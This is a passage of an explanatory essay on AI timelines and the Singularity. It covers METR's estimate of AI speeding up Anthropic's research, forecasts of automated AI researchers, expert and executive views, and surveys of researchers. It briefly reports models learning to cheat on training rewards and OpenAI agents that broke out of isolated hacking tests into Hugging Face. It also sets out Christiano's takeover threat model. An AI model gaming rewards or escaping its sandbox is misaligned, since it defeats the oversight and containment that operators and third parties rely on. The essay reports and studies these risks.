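Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR admitted that readers therefore have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show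 other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

The philosopher Toby Ord read the public evidence differently. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. A jump in the middle of a short series looks like a steeper trend if the analyst allows only for a change of slope. When Ord allowed for the jump, he found that progress was only 1.4 times as fast. That is within METR's range but would leave much less of the speed-up to attribute to AI. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research, replied that the test scores were not METR's main reason, only the part that Anthropic had not redacted. He may be right, but his reply can't persuade anyone who hasn't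 seen the redacted evidence.

METR itself listed further weaknesses. The index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate progress on messier work. Progress may have been unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, which would make 2026 look fast. Anthropic's gain was also smaller when METR compared it with other companies' models, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with them. METR found no major bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this finding and had changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the study.

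Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that METR's independence also has limits. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. One of the report's co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR has since changed its rules so that anyone who receives such an offer must withdraw.

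Anthropic had committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI doubled the pace of its research progress. In August it said that the speed-up was below a factor of two, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. In November, according to Rodriguez, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share sale that it had passed this threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expected of its next models. Anthropic had a reason to delay saying so because of its commitments, but also a reason to say so because it was selling shares.

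### From a factor of two to a forecast for 2027

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project changed its dates. The group first asked how much of the faster pace was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues put it at a factor of 1.7. Two simple calculations give nearly the same answer. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, the factor is

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8,

and if it accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, the factor is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

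Speeding up overall progress 1.7 times is much harder than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. If progress grows with the 0.4 power of research labour when computing power is fixed, labour has to become 1.7^(1/0.4) ≈ 3.8 times as productive to speed up progress 1.7 times. The exponent is only an illustration, but with any exponent below one, productivity has to rise by a larger factor than progress.

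The group compared this speed with *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario in which companies automate AI research during 2027 and humans go extinct in one ending. Progress now seemed five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), AI that could replace a company's human researchers, would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
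|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

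All the members concluded that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

The agreement between the methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, partly with numbers that its own staff or models supplied. For the last method, the group used the full model to produce many possible futures and discarded those that didn't reach a speed-up of 1.7 by November 2026. Fewer than 4% reached it by then, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress. Either something very unlikely happened or the model is wrong, and the method also depends on assuming the first. Lifland and colleagues looked for what was wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

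The dates also depend heavily on how fast the speed-up is growing. The group considered a case in which AI made progress 1.2 times as fast as normal in May 2026 and 1.7 times as fast in November. The extra speed would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, and the same proportional growth would make progress about 3.5 times as fast as normal by May 2027. If the May 2026 figure had been 1.5 instead, progress would be about twice as fast as normal by May 2027. METR's uncertainty easily covers the difference between 1.2 and 1.5.

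The group has moved its dates in both directions. After publishing a scenario set in 2027, Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that he expected AGI around 2030. By August 2026 he gave a 50% chance of SAR before 2029. The two forecasts are for different milestones, but his timelines had clearly shortened. Eli Lifland's changed more. According to thezvi, his median for SAR moved from about 2030 to 2027 within three months. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but the largest single influence here was an estimate whose basis is mostly secret. The group has no AI product to sell, but it campaigns for a pause in AI development, and an early date both supports that campaign and vindicates its best-known scenario.

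Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's result should have surprised nobody, but he still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if it had not arrived by the end of 2028.

### Greenblatt and Christiano

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported for the news site Defense One on 19 November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the next year. The title appears to quote Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, because Rodriguez attributes the same admission to him. Greenblatt's mistake was to expect AI to make progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026, and he said METR's report made him think superintelligence within one to two years was much more likely. His colleague Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

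Paul Christiano's warnings received more attention because of his standing. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made ChatGPT possible. He later headed safety at the US government's AI agency and now leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. He also sits on the board of the foundation that oversees OpenAI. In November 2026, speaking only for himself, he gave three Hinton Lectures, a series that Geoffrey Hinton hosts. He opened with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

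He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US army. He thought much of the risk was further out, but that there was meaningful risk even within six to twelve months. He expected AI to start automating AI research, as it had already begun to automate mathematics, and thought this could soon produce billions of AI agents better than the best humans at almost everything. He also thought that rewarding models for high scores during training teaches some of them to cheat, and that punishing them for it sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

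In April 2023 Christiano put the chance that AI would eventually take over at 22%. In the lectures he said the chance would be "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. The two estimates are not comparable, because the first covered every path that development might take and the second covers only the most reckless. He called the risk on the path he expects "exceptionally high" but gave no number, because he thinks no model or set of past cases can supply one.

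Christiano's view of the timing has changed more clearly. In October 2023 he gave a 15% chance by 2030, and 40% by 2040, of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy. By 2026 he saw serious danger before the end of 2029. The two forecasts are still not exactly comparable, because an AI that could build a Dyson sphere would be far more advanced than one that could overpower a government. Mother Jones reports that his wife, Ajeya Cotra of METR, is almost as alarmed, and that even among people who worry about such risks, most expect them in a few years, not a few months.

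### Sutskever, Karpathy and LeCun

Several researchers with at least as much technical standing expected a longer wait. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that a system able to learn as well as a person, and so become superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the same range in 2023, but counting from 2025 moves it from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. Sutskever thought models generalise much worse than people do. A model may do very well on a test and then fail at a similar practical task, because it learns less from many examples of one kind of problem than a person would from a few. He expected companies to need new ideas as well as more computing power. His own company asks investors to fund the search for such ideas, so he too benefits if people believe his forecast.

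Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, who later led AI development at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He was thinking of an AI that could do an employee's job, and he said existing systems lacked several necessary abilities, including continuing to learn on the job and using a computer reliably. He expected reliability to come slowly because of his experience with self-driving cars. Getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as getting from 99% to 99.9%, and a dependable product needs several such steps. Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer, because coding tools were changing the profession so fast. This didn't contradict his forecast for the rest of an employee's work, but it was a sign that programming, an important part of that work, had changed faster than he expected.

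In 2024 Yann LeCun conceded that human-level AI might be less than a decade away. In March 2025 he said there was no way scaling up language models would produce it within two years. That claim could be right even if another method produced human-level AI soon after March 2027. He left Meta around the end of 2025 and started a company to pursue the world-model approach he had proposed in 2022.

These three forecasts all predate METR's report, so none of them is an answer to it.

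### Marcus and Naam on what the tests leave out

Gary Marcus and the technology writer Ramez Naam doubted the measurements. METR also publishes a well-known chart of the longest software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026 the chart put Mythos at sixteen hours or more, and many people panicked. Marcus pointed out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a model succeeds only half the time on tasks of its charted length. At an 80% success rate the lengths are much shorter, and there are no figures for 95% or 99%. The chart also covers only software, so it doesn't show that Mythos could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. He thought much of the recent gain came from conventional programs that check the model's work, which he saw as support for the hybrid systems he had long advocated.

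A 50% success rate matters less when someone can tell success from failure. A project made of ten such tasks, all of which must succeed the first time, would work about once in a thousand attempts. But if a program can easily check each result, the model can try again, and five independent attempts at a task have about a 97% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵). Programs can often check software this way, but they usually can't check whether a research direction is good. Marcus's objection is therefore weaker against forecasts of automated coding than against forecasts of a machine that replaces human researchers entirely.

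Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the charts with records of how AI performs inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, models completed tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from test scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would need, but an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, which could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold.

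If real tasks were lengthening as fast as test tasks, even the full gap would mean a delay of only about 20 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings and each would take four months. Naam's more important finding is that real tasks weren't keeping pace. Between June and October 2026, the length of the tasks that models handled at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the gap will widen every month. Five months is a short period, however, and staff may hand over harder and vaguer tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

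OpenAI's research, published later in November with richer data than METR could show, supports Naam on this point. Mother Jones reports that on a measure similar to the one behind METR's factor of two, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models improved. Its researchers still valued AI's help, and many employees used AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI has said it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which gave it a commercial reason to report a bigger effect, so its small figure is fairly credible. Both results can be true if Anthropic was catching up with its rivals or using AI more effectively in research.

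Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much came from AI. This doesn't flatly contradict METR's finding, which ruled out only training compute, because research also needs staff and computing power for experiments. If spending is the main cause, progress will slow when companies can no longer multiply their budgets, which they can't do at the current rate much beyond 2030. If AI is the main cause, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, as I. J. Good argued, unless further improvements get harder to find at least as quickly. Naam criticised Anthropic for withholding evidence that might settle the question, and called on AI companies to compete in publishing such data.

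## 2016 to 2026: other names for the Singularity, and the return of the word

In 2026 METR and the AI Futures Project were studying whether machines that do AI research would set off runaway progress. I. J. Good had raised that question in 1958, and Vernor Vinge had made it part of what he called the Singularity, but most people who took it up after 2016 used other names. Sam Altman suggested a reason in his December 2017 blog post "The Merge". He wrote that people in Silicon Valley used to talk about the singularity, but the idea now felt "uncomfortable and real enough that many seem to avoid naming it at all". He gave no examples, and the people who introduced new terms had their own reasons.

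### Transformative AI and powerful AI

In May 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, explained why it was making the risks of AI a priority. He used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a bigger one. His examples included AI that could do everything a scientist does in developing a technology of that importance, and AI that could do most of the jobs of 2016 unaided, at about the cost of a human worker. Surveillance systems or autonomous weapons would also count if they changed the world as much. He defined the term by the AI's effects because a system could have effects on this scale while lacking many human abilities.

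Transformative AI is closest to the accelerating-change version of the Singularity, since it concerns a jump in the pace of history. It doesn't require machines that design ever better machines. It also leaves out Vinge's horizon, because comparing a future event to the industrial revolution assumes that people can say something useful about it. Karnofsky knew the older word well, having published a long critique of the Singularity Institute in 2012. His term did more than give the same idea a respectable name, since a world with transformative AI might contain no machine smarter than people.

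Dario Amodei, who did AI research before he ran a company, was more concerned with how the older terms sounded, and he said so unusually plainly. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and wrote about "powerful AI" instead. He also complained that the few people who discussed radical futures did so in a science-fiction tone, with uploaded minds and space travel, which made others take the claims less seriously.

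Amodei's "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, is close to Good's ultraintelligent machine, which had to surpass people in all of them. Amodei also described millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, while Good had given no such numbers. Amodei thought these copies might achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years.

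Amodei mentioned the Singularity only to reject it, describing it as the belief that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days. He argued correctly that building hardware and experimenting on living things take longer than that, but neither Ray Kurzweil's Singularity nor Good's argument required change that fast. Many people would call ten years of medical progress in one year a Singularity.

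Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from August 2026, reports that Amodei prefers the term "the AI exponential". Mathematically, exponential growth is a more modest claim than a singularity, but the recursive self-improvement he described in September could make growth faster than exponential.

### Superintelligence and recursive self-improvement

Nick Bostrom's 2014 book made "superintelligence" familiar, and AI companies later adopted the term. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control a superintelligence, which it thought could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, who co-led the team, named his next company Safe Superintelligence. The term refers to a level of ability, so it covers Good's machine but not how people might build it. A superintelligence could arrive after thirty years of steady human research, with no explosion. Vinge's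 horizon would follow only if people could not foresee what the superintelligence would do.

Some companies have used "superintelligence" more loosely. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025 and promised everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals. This sounds more like a very capable assistant than the machine Good described as the last invention people would need to make. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio used the word in its full sense that October, when they signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

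"Recursive self-improvement" refers to the process of AI improving AI. Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good's argument implicitly relies on this process repeating. The term does not imply the claims that made the Singularity controversial, because the process can be slow and the machines need to be good only at AI research.

People use "recursive self-improvement" for different degrees of automation. Axios describes full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. In August 2026 it judged that the industry had not reached that point, because people still chose the research goals and checked the results. In May 2026 Demis Hassabis called the current stage "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive.

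Companies readily used this narrower term, recursive self-improvement, in public. Anthropic put it in the subtitle of its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*, which Nolan (2026) covered for Fortune in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. By August, Lilian Weng had left Thinking Machines Lab, a company she co-founded, to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI, and Richard Socher, a researcher on language and AI, had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for a company called Recursive Superintelligence. ICML, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, also scheduled a 2026 workshop on recursive self-improvement.

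The term "recursive self-improvement" is also more practical than "singularity", because METR could try to measure, however imperfectly, how much AI speeds up AI research. Most of the executives who have spoken of the Singularity since 2025 have not said what measurement would show that it had begun.

### What the executives mean by "singularity"

In 2017 Altman noticed that people were avoiding the word "Singularity", and he was later one of the first heads of a leading AI company to bring it back.

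| Date | Speaker | Words | AI researcher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "near the singularity; unclear which side" | No |
| 10 June 2025 | Sam Altman | "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" | No |
| January 2026 | Elon Musk, xAI | "We have entered the Singularity" | No |
| 19 May 2026 | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity" | Yes |
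| July 2026 | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | No |
| Summer 2026 | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" | No |
| 17 October 2026 | Jack Clark, Anthropic | "The singularity is here" | No |

The June 2025 words open a blog post, Altman (2025), *The Gentle Singularity*. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported that people hotly debated them on social media. Kurzweil had used the event horizon as an image for the limit of what people can foresee, but Altman seems to have meant a point of no return, because he went on to describe the 2030s in some detail. He predicted that people would still love their families and swim in lakes, while intelligence and energy became abundant.

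Altman described progress as one smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, which is Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change. He included Good's self-improvement loop only in a "larval" form, in which scientists use AI to do AI research faster. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine, when by default it would not be.

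Altman was more definite about the present in July 2026, on the podcast *Relentless*. He said he had been waiting for this his whole life. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that for the first time in more than a decade he had thought about "what is the next thing". He did not explain in either remark what had happened between June 2025 and July 2026 to put people inside the Singularity.

Musk had used the word in Vinge's sense in a 2023 television interview, comparing the Singularity to a black hole because it is hard to predict what happens afterwards. But in the summer of 2026 his evidence for the Singularity was that AI "is already superhuman at many things". By that standard it could have begun in 1997, when a computer beat the world chess champion, or even earlier, when pocket calculators surpassed people at arithmetic.

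Hassabis, the only AI researcher of the four, used the word to close Google's developer conference. Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, quotes him as saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". The newsletter *AI Radar #27* gives a longer version, in which Hassabis thought people would look back on this time and realise they had been standing in the foothills. The longer wording is more cautious because it is a guess about how the present will look later. He repeated it at Stanford in June, and Stanford GSB (2026) quotes him as imagining the view from ten years ahead.

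Hassabis told Albergotti that the singularity, as he interprets it, "means the era that we're in". That meaning is very broad and fits awkwardly with "foothills", which suggests the singularity is still ahead. Albergotti also reports that Google debated the line before the event and used it deliberately. A week later, Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that some of the terms he used to stir governments, economists and the public were "a little bit provocative". He may well have believed what he said, but he also chose the word for its effect on the audience.

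Clark made the most explicit claim. He co-founded Anthropic but trained as a journalist, and he covered data centres before joining OpenAI in 2016. In the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok, published as Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, he told economists, bankers and policymakers that he believed 2026 had brought convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He described it as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people find it hard to keep up. In May he had written a short story imagining a good singularity (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 458*).

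Clark cited several examples. Some AI systems had proposed solutions to old mathematical problems, and others were operating laboratory equipment. Researchers had used AI to design viruses and identify possible drugs. Anthropic's researchers were producing almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years. These examples show that AI contributes to research, but they don't show whether science as a whole has sped up, which Clark expected to happen "in the coming years".

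Clark quoted Vinge's 1993 essay about what happens when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, but he didn't claim that this had happened yet. He also quoted Vinge's line that "our models must be discarded", but then asked economists to plan for the new conditions, which they can do only if some of their models still work.

### The September 2026 paper on an intelligence explosion

Less than three weeks before the lecture, Clark had signed a more careful paper, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The paper has 22 authors, including three Turing Award winners, Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel that was sceptical of an intelligence explosion in 2009. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz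 signed in a personal capacity, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The main text cites Good and Alan Turing but never uses the word "singularity".

Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic, AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. This requires only AI that can do enough of the research, whereas Good's explosion required a machine that surpasses every person. The paper focuses on the software loop because it has the shortest delays.

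The argument starts with the size of the workforce. If AI matched expert researchers and cost about as much to run as it does today, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of them, while such companies employ thousands. Chan and colleagues argue that numbers matter because progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers. That is a fair point, but adding researchers may help less than losing them hurts, because companies already have the staff to use their computing power, and millions of extra researchers would have to share it.

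The AI workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Whether this speeds up or fades depends on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or r. In the simplest version of the model, r is the number of times software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research effort so far doubles. One more doubling of efficiency therefore needs the total effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling also lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so it takes

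2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before.

If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the last and progress slows. If r is 1.5, each takes about 79% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of four months, ten doublings would take about a year and a half, and the next would take twelve days. Ray Solomonoff made a similar calculation in 1985, without diminishing returns.

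Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates of r were between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed at that level after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

They attach many conditions to this. The estimates of r rely on limited data and simplified models. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and if those experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion. Nobody has published enough data to settle that. There is also no good evidence about which research tasks will be hard to automate. Training runs can take three months or more, and it may not be possible to shorten them. Training data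 could also run short in fields where no program can check a model's answers.

Chan and colleagues state that productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion, though newer systems were probably getting close. The closest they come to giving a date is a tentative extrapolation in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. Some press reports were less careful. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) wrote that, according to the paper, self-improving models "will" create an explosion. Chan and colleagues say only that such models could, and Olson added further down that the researchers thought an explosion far from certain.

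They are firmer about the need to prepare for an explosion. Society might have too little time to adapt to new weapons or job losses, and people might lose control of research they no longer understand. As a small example, they cite agents that OpenAI told to complete hacking tests in isolation, but that coordinated with each other and broke into the AI-sharing site Hugging Face. A company or state might also turn a modest lead into a decisive one. They want governments to require regular reports on how much AI research is automated, place auditors inside companies and develop ways to pause the work. They also warn that a government could abuse such powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

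In September Clark agreed that AI had not yet sped up research enough to set off an explosion, but in an October lecture he told the IMF that the singularity had begun. Both statements can be true only if he meant something broader by "singularity" than the explosion in the paper. His examples from mathematics and biology suggest that he meant AI's effect on science in general. In the newsletter that introduced the lecture, he also used the more cautious phrase "early stages of the singularity".

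### Who still keeps away from the idea

Yann LeCun did not co-write the September paper. He had rejected the Singularity by name in 2014 and a fast takeoff in 2018. In March 2024 he repeated the main point to the podcaster Lex Fridman, saying that he expected AGI to come gradually and that nobody would discover its secret and simply switch on a machine. LeCun avoids the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is not really general. He calls the goal "advanced machine intelligence" and named his new company after it. He objects to the ideas behind both terms, not to the terms' reputation.

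In a 2013 article for The New Yorker, Gary Marcus wrote that once computers can repeatedly reprogram and improve themselves, nobody can simply dismiss the risk of their outwitting people. He does not dismiss the Singularity in principle, but he disputes the claim that language models have brought that stage of self-improvement close. He could change his mind about that without giving up any long-held theory, whereas LeCun would also have to change his view of how fast machines can improve.

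Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, set out the fullest alternative in "AI as Normal Technology", published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" allows for enormous effects. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because, in their view, inventing methods, building products and getting people to adopt them each have their own limits on speed. A hospital, for example, has to test a new system, retrain its staff and work out who is liable for mistakes, and a better model does little to speed up that work.

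Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the effects of AI, so an intelligence explosion inside a laboratory would not refute it. Chan and colleagues accept part of it, writing that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. They also cite research by Narayanan and Kapoor's group on how unreliable AI agents still are. The two sides disagree more about harm. Slow adoption protects people from a technology they have to choose to use, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without Hugging Face having to adopt them. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that people keep such machines under control by monitoring them and limiting what they can reach, as with other dangerous equipment.

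Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their thesis more than they have changed it. In September 2025 they published a guide explaining that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that the thesis doesn't depend on today's AI being weak. In November they published a list of shared views in *Asterisk* magazine with members of the AI Futures Project, who hold nearly the opposite position. The two groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future, that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that an explosion will happen soon, but they do not treat the idea as absurd.

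Others see nothing new to name. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held an expert workshop on automated AI research in July 2025 and reports that some observers regard AI's use in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Programmers have used software to write better software since the first compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into a form the machine can run. But programmers still decided what to build, and the dispute is about whether AI will take over that work.

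### Whether the talk serves the companies

Another objection is that Singularity talk is good for business. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as seeming more like "hustles" or "pitches" than thoughtful remarks about the future. A company that seems close to a turning point in history can raise money more easily and attract ambitious staff. Talk of the distant future may also distract from present complaints about AI, such as lost jobs or unreliable products. Hassabis's admission that he chose provocative words supports part of this criticism, though he gave a public-spirited reason.

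One reply is that not everyone who talks this way has something to sell. Hinton left Google, and Bengio now leads LawZero, a non-profit that works on AI safety. Some of the warnings would also burden the companies if governments acted on them, since the September paper proposes outside auditors and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Critics can answer that even a call for rules may help the leading firms, because large companies cope with regulation better than small ones. On either side of this argument, a speaker's motives don't determine whether the claim is true.

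The criticism is most damaging to vague claims. If the singularity means "the era that we're in", no evidence could show that Hassabis was wrong, and the word does little except create excitement. Chan and colleagues, by contrast, name a number, r, that could turn out to be below 1, and ask companies to disclose the data needed to estimate it.

Academics have incentives too, which discourage them from discussing an intelligence explosion. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. A doctoral student told them that anyone who raised the subject in academic circles risked "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A researcher at a leading AI company said people in universities felt unable to discuss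 it for fear of losing funding. But researchers at the companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. More sceptical interviewees pointed out that these companies answer to investors and so have a reason to overpromise.

### Laboratories and universities

By 2025, researchers at the leading companies had largely stopped avoiding the subject. Everyone Field and colleagues interviewed from those companies took part in regular internal discussions of recursive improvement. Of all 25 interviewees, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks of AI. All but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion, and those two mainly disliked the term.

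These numbers probably overstate how comfortable the field is. The interviewers invited 182 people and 25 accepted, and someone who finds the subject embarrassing is less likely to agree to an hour-long interview about it. The interviewers found seven of the 25 by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through professional contacts and the recommendations of earlier interviewees. Nine of the 25 worked or studied at universities, too few to represent academic AI research, and these academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth. One of them, a professor from China, said that people there mostly thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies cared more about making money from applications.

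Senior researchers outside the companies now discuss the subject in public too. Barto, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Sheila McIlraith of Toronto signed the September paper, alongside Hinton and Bengio. Horvitz's 2009 panel wanted to reassure the public, but he and his new co-authors now ask governments to prepare.

The word "singularity" has come back mostly through company executives. The September paper does not use it, and among the speakers in the table only Hassabis has a research career in AI. Some researchers at the companies like the word. One told Field and colleagues that "though it is mocked, the term singularity is good", because he could not see what the world would look like after people had built something that improved itself so quickly. That is Vinge's original meaning, which most of the executives have dropped.

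## What surveys and collections of forecasts show, 1973 to 2026

Famous researchers are a small and unusual part of their field, and the public mostly hears from those who choose to speak. Surveys collect answers to the same question from many researchers, most of them little known, so they are a better guide to what the whole field expected.

Donald Michie ran the earliest well-known survey in 1972 and published it the next year. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI how long it would take computers to reach adult human-level intelligence. They could choose 5, 10, 20 or 50 years, or more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Someone who expected a wait of 30 years had to pick 20 or 50, so the result is rough.

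Forty years later, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of conferences on AGI, members of Greece's AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2025, first published in 2016) put the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at around 2040 to 2050. It used the easier definition of HLMI, which covers only most professions.

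Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run the longest series of surveys. They write to every author they can reach who recently published at leading machine-learning conferences, and ask about HLMI in the harder sense, which covers every task. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first survey, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covered the 2023 survey and compared it with one from 2022. The group ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives its main results in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

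The Forecasting Research Institute instead questions the same people repeatedly, through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes computer scientists, economists and policy specialists, and a separate group of "superforecasters" who have done well on earlier questions. The institute published the panel's forecast dates for AGI in June 2026, in "Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines".

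| Asked in | Survey | Replies | Response rate | Event | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Michie | 67 | – | Adult human-level intelligence | 2022 | 50 |
| 2012–13 | Müller and Bostrom | 170 | 31% | HLMI, easier definition | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | AI Impacts | 352 | 21% | HLMI, harder definition | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | AI Impacts | 738 | 17% | Same | 2060 | 37 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | 2,778 | 15% | Same | 2047 | 24 |
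| December 2024 | AI Impacts | 1,580 | 10% | Same | 2042 | 18 |
| 2026 | LEAP experts | Standing panel | – | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 24 |

LEAP's median year of 2050 is later than 2042, but it assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that a median chance of 80%. A forecaster who held both views would give a chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050, and would reach 50% some years later. LEAP also defines AGI strictly, as a system that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The superforecasters' date, under the same condition, was 2047.

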